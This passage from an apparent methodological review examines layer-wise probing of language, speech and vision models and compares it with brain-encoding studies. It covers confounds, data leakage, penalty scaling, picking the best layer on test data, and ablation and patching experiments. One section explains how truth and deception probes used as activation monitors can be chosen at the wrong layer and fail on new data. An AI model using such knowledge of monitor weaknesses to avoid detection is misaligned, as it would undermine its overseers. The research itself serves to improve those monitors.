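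A confound can also affect some layers more than others, so the same probe accuracy can mean different things at different layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." These layers probably encode whether the city and country belong together, which makes a plain statement true but a negated one false. The probes worked on both kinds of statement only from the middle layers onwards. A researcher who tested only plain statements would see a plateau from layer 4 and might conclude that the model already represented truth there.

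### Related examples on both sides of the split

Shuffled splits inflate fMRI scores because scans taken close together in time resemble each other. Separate prompts to a language model do not have this problem, since the activations for one prompt do not depend on which prompt the researcher ran before. In probe datasets, leakage comes from related texts. A dataset may contain several versions of one question or hundreds of sentences from one template, and tokens from the same document share context through attention. If a random split puts related examples in both the training and test sets, the probe can use what it learned about the question or document instead of the property.

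Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to detect a conflict between a passage and what the model already knows. The examples came in pairs, one with a conflict and one without. With a random split, accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because a test prompt often had a near-copy in the training data with the opposite label, and the probe tended to repeat that label. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy at layer 8 to 56%. The best layer reached about 88%, so the leak had made the gap between early and later layers look much larger than it was.

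*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps pairs together for the same reason, since both members share the text of the question. But leakage isn't inevitable. For probes that detect corrupted reasoning, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary split with one that kept all variants of a problem together. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.003 in each of five models.

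Leakage and correlated features have to be dealt with separately. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), balancing the topics in a collection of homepages fixed a topic confound but left leakage between items from the same snapshot. The study therefore splits data by a natural unit, such as a court case or a question, and treats the search for confounds as a separate task. In a collection of captions, presenting both classes in the same format lowered the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.730.

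### Layers with different scales and dimensions

The invented network in which layer 4 tripled a number showed how scale alone can move a peak. The same thing can happen whenever researchers use one penalty for every layer. Suppose one layer has activations H and another has the same activations at c times the scale. Ridge regression on the second layer minimises

‖y − cHw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Writing v for cw turns this into

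‖y − Hv‖² + (λ/c²)‖v‖²

If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's, the same penalty λ has a hundredth of the effect on it. The residual stream often grows with depth as layers add to it, so a fixed penalty tends to restrict early layers most. This favours late layers if the penalty is too strong for the early ones, but it favours early layers if the penalty is too weak to stop overfitting in the late ones.

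Sahoo and colleagues used the same penalty at every layer, and accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32. Scale may have contributed to the rise, though nobody has tested this. Poulis and colleagues also used one setting throughout, which could have shifted some of their profiles but doesn't easily explain why the probes reversed on negated statements.

One remedy is to standardise each activation before fitting the probes, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) did. It found that activation variances can differ substantially between layers. Choosing λ separately for each layer, as many EEG researchers do, should also remove most of the problem if the range of candidate values is wide enough. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) adjusts the candidate values to each layer's scale.

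In practice, the scale of the activations often has little effect on a probe's accuracy. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compared probes on raw activations with probes on normalised ones by the share of grammatical links between words that each recovered. The best score was 0.7755 with raw activations and 0.7741 with normalised ones, the latter one point earlier in the network. Scores differed by 0.005 on average, and by more than 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the raw activations grew sharply. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) also found that scaling every activation vector to the same length hardly changed the accuracy of its probes.

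Scale matters more when a property changes the activations only slightly. In the counting study, the vectors for neighbouring numbers were so close together that the probe needed very large weights to separate them. Accuracy improved as the penalty became weaker, up to a peak of 67.1%. A stronger penalty kept the weights too small, so a researcher using one might have concluded that the layer did not distinguish the numbers.

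Layers also differ in how many directions their activations spread over. The flexibility of a ridge regression depends on its effective number of parameters,

Σ dᵢ / (dᵢ + λ)

where dᵢ is the sum of squared activations along the i-th principal component. Suppose the dᵢ of each of two layers add up to 1,000, and λ is 100. If the first layer spreads this evenly over 10 directions, it has 10 × 100/200 = 5 effective parameters. If the second spreads it over 100, it has 100 × 10/110, or about 9. The same penalty then allows a much more flexible regression on the second layer.

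Dimensionality may affect brain scores as well as probe accuracy. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), the layers that best predicted fMRI and ECoG were usually within one layer of the peak in intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers it takes to describe the activations. The study attributes this to more abstract linguistic features, but a layer with a higher intrinsic dimension may simply give the regression more ways to fit the brain responses. Scores and intrinsic dimension rose together during training, which fits both explanations. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023), Martin, Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of their probes' success to the high dimensionality of speech models and part to what the models learned.

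On a small dataset, even a random direction can score far from chance. Yen used 170 claims to test whether the conflict probe worked on a new task, and scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions. At layer 28, the middle 95% of the random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. A probe that scored 0.85 would be no further from the usual baseline of 0.5 than many of these random directions.

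### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Suppose a language model has 32 layers, and a probe on any of them would get 80% right with unlimited test data. With 400 test items, the standard error of each accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would on average be about 2.07 standard errors too high by chance, or 84.1%. A researcher who reported that score would overstate the accuracy by about four points and single out a layer that is no better than the rest.

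The errors are correlated across layers because the probes share the same test items and neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. Suppose the correlation between any two layers' errors is 0.75. Error shared by all layers doesn't change their ranking. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.75) = 1 point, so the highest score would average about 82.1%. The correlation halves the amount by which the highest score overstates accuracy, but which layer scores highest is still entirely due to chance.

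The same problem occurs in brain studies. Alickovic and colleagues also used their encoding models to identify which talker a listener was attending to. Features from layer 5 of HuBERT gave 79% accuracy, versus 75% for the speech envelope (p = 0.032). Layer 5 also had the highest brain score in the same recordings, and the researchers don't report using separate data to choose it. The p-value does not account for the choice among layers, so the gain is less certain than it looks.

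Yen shows how much the number of layers tested can affect statistical significance. At layer 18, the conflict probe beat random directions with p = 0.046, but correcting for the 21 layers tested raised the p-value to 0.93. Only layer 28, the last one, remained significant, and only with some ways of drawing the random directions. That layer is also hard to compare with the others because the software returned its activations after a final normalisation, which reduced their average length from 393 at layer 27 to 273.

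Researchers can avoid inflating a layer's accuracy by choosing the layer on validation data and scoring it once on separate test data. To claim that the chosen layer is better than another, they still need to test the difference in accuracy between the two.

### What exact activations change

Language-model activations have no equivalent of the sensor noise in EEG, because running the same prompt again gives the same numbers apart from tiny rounding differences. Mixing at the scalp has no close equivalent either. The residual stream combines the output of many layers, but software can record each layer's contribution before the model adds it. Recording time hardly matters, because a model can process millions of words without the fatigue or boredom that limits recordings from people.

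Small differences between layers are therefore easier to detect. With 400 test items, 80% accuracy and independent errors, the difference between two layers has a standard error of about 2.8 points. With 40,000 items, the standard error is about 0.28 points, so a one-point difference would be clearly significant. Testing both layers on the same items usually makes the comparison even more precise.

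The difference is no easier to interpret, though. A layer might lead by one point because it computes the property, stores it in a clearer format, has larger activations or encodes a stronger confound. In the experiment on cities, including negated statements revealed that the score at layer 4 was misleading. Testing more plain statements would only have made that score more precise.

Labels can also be scarce when activations are plentiful. Yen had only 67 examples of the main behaviour studied, in which a model contradicts a passage by substituting its own knowledge.

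| Confound in brain studies | In language-model probes | How it appears | Evidence from probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated features | Carries over | The label coincides with format, topic or prompt | Devbunova: 94.5% of rewritten requests misclassified |
| Leakage between training and test data | Carries over in altered form | Shared questions, templates or documents, not closeness in time | Yen: 24.4% with a leak, 56% without |
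| Different scales under one penalty | Carries over, often weakly | A fixed penalty restricts some layers more than others | *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*: peak moved by one step |
| Different effective dimensions | Carries over | The same penalty allows more flexibility at some layers | Not isolated in language models; Martin and colleagues give indirect evidence from speech models |
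| Best layer chosen on the test data | Carries over | The highest score is partly luck | Yen: p rose from 0.046 to 0.93 after correction |
| Sensor noise | Does not carry over | Software reads activations exactly | None needed |
| Mixing at the scalp | Does not carry over | Software can record each layer's contribution | None needed |
| Limited recording time | Does not carry over | Text is plentiful, but labels may be scarce | None needed |

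### When a claim about the brain depends on a claim about a network

Brain studies also use conclusions from layer-wise analyses of networks, because researchers need evidence beyond a layer's brain score to call it "acoustic" or "lexical". Anderson and colleagues assumed that Whisper's encoder becomes more linguistic with depth, and cited earlier findings that speech models encode phonemes and, to some degree, syntax and meaning. They also relied on a link between wav2vec2's middle layers and word meaning to explain why layer 7 of that model predicted EEG best.

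Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, provide evidence for that link. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of numbers that correlate most strongly, and estimated the mutual information between clusters of activations and labels. They chose these methods over training classifiers because a classifier's results can depend on its design. In the 12-layer wav2vec2, the earliest layers mainly reflected the sound. Information about speech sounds peaked around layers 6 and 7. Similarity to GloVe vectors, which represent words by the contexts they occur in, was highest at layers 7 and 8. Later layers became more like the input again.

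These methods have some of the same weaknesses as probes. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, so a layer could resemble GloVe by identifying words without representing their meanings. The GloVe peak was narrower than the one for word identity, which suggests that the measure captured more than word identity, but Pasad and colleagues did not control for word identity in that comparison. They also warn that a score may fall because information has spread beyond the word's own stretch of audio, not because the layer has lost it. If an EEG study calls layer 7 semantic on this evidence, its claim about the brain is uncertain for the same reasons.

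A description of what each layer encodes may not apply to another network with the same number of layers. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) found that the layers where information about speech sounds and words is concentrated depend on the training objective. These layers can differ even within one family of models. HuBERT's training has two stages, and the second trains a new network on new target labels. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues found that information about phoneme identity moved to the upper-middle layers under the second-stage targets.

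This may also explain why HuBERT's EEG peak was at layer 5 in one study and layer 9 in the other. Alickovic and colleagues report that their English-trained version learned from labels based on the sound's frequency content, as in the first stage. If Anderson and colleagues used a second-stage version, phoneme information was probably in higher layers of their network, which could have moved the EEG peak to a later layer. Running both versions on the same EEG data would test this.

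Martin and colleagues found that probes could recover both fine phonetic detail and more abstract phoneme categories from the early layers of speech models. If early layers predict EEG responses best, those responses could therefore reflect either kind of information.

Probing the same networks that predict the brain data gives more direct evidence. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) probes each layer for spectral features, speech sounds, words and a sentence's "phonetic type". The last task shows how a confound in probing could carry over to a claim about the brain. Its labels (SA, SX and SI) come from the TIMIT speech corpus, in which all speakers read the same two SA sentences. A probe could therefore identify the SA class by recognising a few words, whereas the study assumes that the task requires combining phonetic patterns across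 the whole sentence.

### Choosing a layer for truth and deception probes

Before deploying a monitor that reads a model's activations while the model is in use, developers have to choose which layer or layers to read, using the data they already have. Several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that a layer chosen this way will work as well on new data.

Von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on a held-out part of each probe's training data. This usually gave a middle layer, but for two probes it would have given layers 4 and 5. For those two, they instead used performance on a separate role-play dataset, as the probes' developers had done, which gave layers 22 and 36. Data held out from a training set normally contain the same confounds as the rest of it, so an early layer that makes a confound easy to read can do as well in validation as a layer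 that represents truth.

In Devbunova's experiment, one of these probes remained unreliable even at a later layer, chosen with role-play data. Its AUROC there still fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt. No reported layer corrected for the confounded training data.

Yen found that accuracy on the original task was a poor guide to performance on a new one. At layer 20, the conflict probe had 88% accuracy on held-out training examples but an AUROC of only 0.63 on the most carefully matched new comparison. At layer 28, the last layer, accuracy was 82% and the AUROC was 0.98. This result doesn't justify choosing the last layer in general, because its advantage became apparent only after testing and may not apply to other models or tasks.

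The best layer also depends on what makes a statement true. Poulis and colleagues could decode the truth of simple facts from early to middle layers, but arithmetic and counting over longer lists became decodable later. At layer 25, a probe trained on counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So that layer contained information about truth for the harder task, but the probe trained on the easier task could not decode it.

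Another risk is that late layers may mainly encode the answer the model is about to give, which is the wrong signal for a lie detector. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained probes in contexts where a model answered truthfully, so the correct answer and the model's answer were the same. When the contexts changed, the probes still tracked the correct answer at middle layers but reversed at later ones.

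*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy at predicting a model's true-or-false answer peaked at layer 14 of 32 in one model and layer 21 of 42 in another. These results make middle layers a reasonable starting point, but probing at a similar depth does not guarantee similar performance on new kinds of deception.

Some researchers use examples from the evaluation data to choose a probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) focused on layer 20 after preliminary experiments with three layers. It then chose its best general probe using 50 examples set aside from each of three of its ten evaluation datasets. The other seven datasets are therefore a better test of how that probe handles new kinds of deception. The study also reports the best probe for each dataset, which shows what would be possible if a monitor's developers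 knew exactly which probe to use, though in practice they would not.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends testing one unchanged probe across conditions and reporting its scores beside those of newly trained probes. If a new probe succeeds at a layer where the old one fails, the information is still available there, but the old probe no longer decodes it correctly. Developers could also choose the layer using data in which a suspected confound predicts the opposite of the correct label. For the statements about cities, adding negated examples to the validation data would have ruled out layers 4 to 10.

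## Whether the layer that predicts best is the layer that does the work

A layer's score does not depend on the network's output, so the best-scoring layer need not be one that the network relies on. To learn whether a network computes a property at a layer, or uses that layer's encoding of it, researchers have to change the layer's activations and measure the effect on the output. In several such experiments, changing the activations that scored best had little effect on the output, while changing some that scored worse had a large effect.

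### Removing a decoded direction

A linear probe that separates singular from plural subjects defines a direction in the activations. Moving a vector along that direction makes the probe more confident that the subject is plural. A researcher can test whether the network uses this direction at layer 7 in three steps:

1. Fit the probe at layer 7 and take its direction v, scaled to length 1.
2. Measure how far each activation vector h extends along v, which is the number h·v, and subtract that much of v. The new vector is h′ = h − (h·v)v.
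3. Run the remaining layers on h′ and compare the output with that of the unaltered network.

With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), h·v is 2, so h′ = h − 2v = (0.8, −0.6). This vector has no component along v, so the probe now gives the same answer for every sentence. If the network starts to continue "The letters from my aunt" with "was", some later step used that direction. An earlier layer may have added the plural marking, so the test does not show that layer 7 computed it.

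One probe rarely finds every direction that reveals a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore fitted a probe, removed its directions, fitted another to what was left, and continued until no linear classifier could do clearly better than guessing the most common label. They did this for six grammatical properties in BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time because it could see the word it had to predict.

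| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
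| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal (p = 0.87). With only six properties, the test could detect only a very strong correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a network can encode information in a layer without using it from there.

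The result for grammatical roles is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly all the information, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. When BERT had to guess a hidden word instead, its accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal. By the researchers' rule, that gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles in that task.

They then removed the 12-class part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. When the word was visible, probes could decode this information at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it hurt performance by far the most at layer 11, where performance fell 41 points more than after random removal. When the word was hidden, removal hurt performance most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes decoded the information accurately only towards the last layers.

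Such results show from which layers BERT uses a property. Elazar and colleagues interpret them as showing which layers process it, and partly disagree with the order that Tenney and colleagues found. But BERT could work out parts of speech at layer 2 and not need them until after layer 11. A small effect at an early layer is also ambiguous, because later layers can rebuild what the researcher removed. When the word was visible, removing a property from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points.

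### Patching activations from one run into another

Activation patching does not need a probe. To test the vector at "aunt" in layer 7, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the network on "The letters from my aunt" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The letter from my aunt" up to layer 7, and replace the vector at "aunt" with the saved one.
3. Run the remaining layers and check whether the probability of "were" has risen.

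If patching changes the output, the saved vector carries something that differs between the two sentences, and later steps use it. Patching can detect information in any format, including those a linear probe would miss. But it replaces the whole vector, so the two sentences should differ only in the property of interest.

Patching can also help show where a network computes something. If patching just before layer 7's attention has no effect, but patching just after it changes the verb, then that attention step brought the information to "aunt".

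In a variant called causal tracing, researchers add noise to part of the input, then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more the probability of the original answer recovers, the more of the fact those activations are said to contain. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completed "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Random noise in the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001.

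Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit when changing a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, and used an editing method called ROME to rewrite the weights of one MLP at a time so that the model would give a chosen false answer. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was larger (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

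These percentages exaggerate how badly tracing failed. Edits at every tested layer except the last achieved, on average, over 96% of the possible improvement, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the others. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the network normally stores the fact there.

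### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching throughout a 12-layer vision transformer. This kind of network divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus an extra vector, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. The researchers trained the network to count the black shapes in an image, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes.

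Their most revealing test used one image with objects A and B and another with only A. They took the vector for A from the two-object run and put it in the same place in the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, although A looked identical in both images. The vector must have carried information about the rest of the image, but at that depth probes were poor at decoding the count from such vectors. In the final layers, probes were over 90% accurate, but replacing the vector had no effect.

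The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still copying information from the object vectors into the CLS token, which would weaken the effect of an earlier patch.

The patterns held in 20 pairs of images. The finding that decodable object vectors can have no effect on the answer is solid, although the architecture guarantees part of it, because the network does not use the object vectors after the last layer. The opposite finding, that poorly decodable vectors can drive the answer, is less certain. The probes had to distinguish ten counts after training on only 750 images, while the main patching test compared only one object with two. A probe trained for that easier distinction might have succeeded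 in the middle layers.

### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". The correct procedure for this task is known exactly. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to identify the most recently opened bracket that has not been closed, which is called the top of the stack.

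The researchers decoded the top of the stack, the depth (how many brackets are open) and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. They read the top of the stack directly from the attention pattern, since the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the correct bracket. They used probes for the other two.

Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task, although the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing a few distance directions had almost no effect either. But when the researchers blocked the second layer's attention to the correct opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random bracket.

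Patching then located the step in the second layer's attention. Restoring the correct activations just before it repaired none of the errors, and restoring them just after it repaired all of them. This is good evidence that the second layer's attention brings the needed information to the place where the network makes its prediction, a claim that a layer's score can't support.

The networks seem to use depth and distance to find the right bracket, even though removing these properties from the residual stream has little effect. Sharma and colleagues also altered the vectors that determine where attention goes, and found that the depth and distance directions help to steer it.

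The same kind of network gave similar results when it had to match a verb to its subject despite distracting nouns in between. Blocking the verb's attention to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of the four networks trained. The fourth had learned the same task but presumably got the information another way.

### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

A probe's direction can combine many finer features, and the network may use only some of them. Tiwari and colleagues examined this in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual statements incorrectly. Their probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They broke down the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a learned set of 16,384.

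The researchers ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe, and by how much a tiny change in it would affect the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two lists had only two of their top 16 features in common. The researchers then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed:

| What they removed at layer 20 | Answers changed |
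|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

So the model uses the probe's direction, but the features most aligned with it account for a fairly small part of the effect. Removing those features shifted the probe's reading over three times as much as removing the features ranked high on both lists.

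The researchers chose the second set partly for its likely effect on the output, so some advantage is unsurprising, but the top features by that criterion alone changed only 5.4% of answers. The gap between the two sets also narrowed when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest. Features high on both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, and features high only on the probe's list changed 8.5%, so the probe-only features also affect the answers.

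Even if the model uses the direction, it may not use it to recognise truth. In one run, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features clearly push the model towards answering "True", but the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on them to tell true statements from false ones. It also can't show whether layer 20 is special, because the researchers intervened at only one layer.

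### A probe that scores 100% at every layer

Predictive accuracy can be about the same at every layer even when the layers differ greatly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. One of their text-only tasks is to decide whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, and another is to decide whether a logical expression is true. A probe told the two tasks apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, because the tasks use different words.

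The researchers then removed a single direction, the difference between the model's average vectors for text and for images. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on the logic task by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 6 or layer 7 lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points, removing it at any of layers 0 to 4 lowered it by at most 6, and removing it at layer 20 had no detectable effect. Removing random directions did not reproduce this pattern.

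The probe and removal results are only partly comparable, because the probe was used to identify which task the model was doing, while the removed direction separates text from images. When Zhang and colleagues limited the probe to the removed direction, it scored 100% at layer 5, averaged 98% across layers 7 to 15, and averaged only 68% in later layers. A researcher using this limited probe would have correctly avoided the late layers but could not have singled out layer 5.

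The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a separate run, the same removal at layer 5 lowered accuracy by only 13.2 points. Both tasks have two possible answers, but the unaltered model got only about 40% right on each, below the 50% expected from guessing. If removal had only made the model lose track of its position, accuracy should have moved towards 50%. In the main run it fell to about 14%, so removal probably also disturbed how the model answered the navigation questions. The logic results at least rule out a general failure to answer.

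### How interventions can mislead

An ideal removal would erase all of one property and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both aims from 0 to 1. Completeness, C, measures how fully the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, S, measures how far it leaves other properties alone. (This is unrelated to the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.) The overall reliability is

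2CS / (C + S)

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0. With completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.5, reliability is about 0.64. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these measures to compare interventions on Llama-3-8B. It calculates selectivity from how much an intervention shifts a probe's predictions about another property, so the measure would miss damage to a property that nobody probed.

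*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful intervention may erase the target more completely but also do more collateral damage, making it hard to tell whether the erasure or the damage changed the model's behaviour.

Removing one property is likely to remove information about others that are correlated with it. For example, words in certain grammatical roles tend to occur at certain positions, so removing the roles can remove some information about position. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back after removal and retraining its final step. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so removing the roles had also removed other information.

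The removal method can be too crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the procedure for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions the original method found. This did not happen with two more precise methods, one of which removes only the differences between the average vectors of the classes. Some early results may therefore reflect the removal method more than they reflect BERT.

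Patching can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. In one of Huang and Chang's tests, the original image had three objects and the altered one had only a rectangle. When the rectangle's vector from the original image was patched into the network's run on the altered image, the network answered two, which is wrong for both images. Its response to this mixed state may not reflect how it normally counts. The noise added in causal tracing raises the same concern.

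Backup pathways can create the opposite problem by hiding a real role. Suppose a network stores the plural marking at both "letters" and "aunt", and produces "were" if either copy is present. Removing one copy wouldn't change the verb, so testing each separately would suggest that the network uses neither. A researcher would have to remove both at once to see the effect.

A null result may also mean that the researcher removed the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, a larger relative of the model above, Zhang and colleagues at first found no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They had calculated the direction without passing real images through the model. When they recalculated it with photographs, removing it from the middle layers lowered navigation accuracy by 33.6 points and barely affected performance on the logic task. A large effect that random directions don't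 reproduce is therefore fairly good evidence that a network uses the removed information, but finding no effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Feeding brain activity into a network

Neuroscientists can rarely intervene in a person's brain as precisely as researchers can in a language model. They can disturb a brain area with electrical or magnetic stimulation, but they can't erase one decoded direction from a listener's cortex or replace its activity with a pattern saved from another sentence. EEG records brain activity but can't change it. If researchers removed the features at layer 5 of HuBERT that predict EEG, they would learn whether HuBERT needs those features, but they wouldn't learn whether the listener needs them.

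Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, used brain recordings to intervene on a network. They reasoned that if a layer really corresponds to a brain region, the region's activity should be able to take the layer's place. They fitted a linear map from brain activity to the activations of one layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. For a new image, they replaced that layer's activations with the translated brain activity, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the network still recognised the object.

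In two human fMRI datasets, every visual region, even V1, the earliest, worked best with the late layers. The third dataset came from electrodes in two monkeys' brains, in the intermediate area V4 and the later area IT, and both areas also worked best with late layers. But when Sexton and Love applied an ordinary encoding model to the same monkey recordings, they found the usual pattern, in which earlier regions match earlier layers.

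Their explanation is that most activity in an early region follows simple features of the image, and an encoding model mainly detects this activity. A smaller part carries information about the object's category, which later regions send back, and the network needs this part to name the object. The timing in the monkeys fits this account. At first, past firing in V4 helped to predict firing in IT. For the information that could drive the network's answer, prediction first ran from IT to V4. This kind of analysis shows that one signal predicts another, but it doesn't establish causation.

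A less interesting explanation is that early layers need fine detail, which brain recordings lack. Sexton and Love respond that noise added to one layer tended to shrink in later layers, so errors in early layers should not build up. They also fed in a compressed version of the images' pixels instead of brain activity, and it worked best with the earliest layers. So the method isn't biased towards late layers when the input is detailed, but it could still be biased for fMRI, which preserves far less detail than the pixels.

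The experiment is a stricter test of correspondence than a brain score, because the translated activity has to produce the right output. However, the network does all the processing after the translation. Success with V1 shows that V1 recordings contain object information that VGG-16's late layers can use. It doesn't show that V1 computes that information or that the rest of the brain uses it from there. For EEG responses to speech, the translation would probably be much poorer, because the recordings follow the speech only weakly.

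### Training a model to match the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva started from BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, and added a component to predict people's fMRI responses to stories from the model's activations. During training, they reversed this component's learning signal when it reached the language model, so the model learned to make its activations less useful for predicting brain responses while ordinary language training continued. The control models were trained the same way, but with the fMRI images in shuffled order, which broke the link between the text and the brain responses.

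Merlin and Toneva kept only the pairs of models in which brain scores differed significantly and language modelling performance did not. They tested these pairs on more than 200 linguistic datasets, and the models with lower brain scores did worse overall. The result was significant for the BERT and Llama models. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings (p = 0.055). Results were inconsistent with the other set, where the training had reduced GPT-2's brain scores less.

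The 200 tests are probes, which measure how well a classifier can read linguistic properties from a model's activations. The experiment therefore shows that making a model worse at predicting the brain also makes linguistic properties harder to decode. This is a narrower finding than the researchers' conclusion that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. The two groups of models did not differ significantly on their own task of predicting words. By the logic of amnesic probing, this suggests that the models did not need much of the lost information for that task, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that they performed equally well.

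General damage to the badly matched models may also account for part of the gap. The added component can learn little from shuffled recordings, so the control models may have changed less during training. But models trained for better brain prediction outperformed the controls in every setting, which damage to the badly matched models cannot explain.

The study provides no evidence for favouring one layer over another, because the researchers measured brain scores only at the last layer and the training could change weights throughout the model. To compare layers, researchers could use an encoding model to find the directions that predict brain activity at each layer, remove them from one layer at a time, and compare the effect on next-word prediction with that of removing random directions of equal size. If the damage peaked at the layer with the highest brain score, this would indicate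 that the network uses the brain-predicting activity at that layer. It would not show whether the brain uses the corresponding activity.
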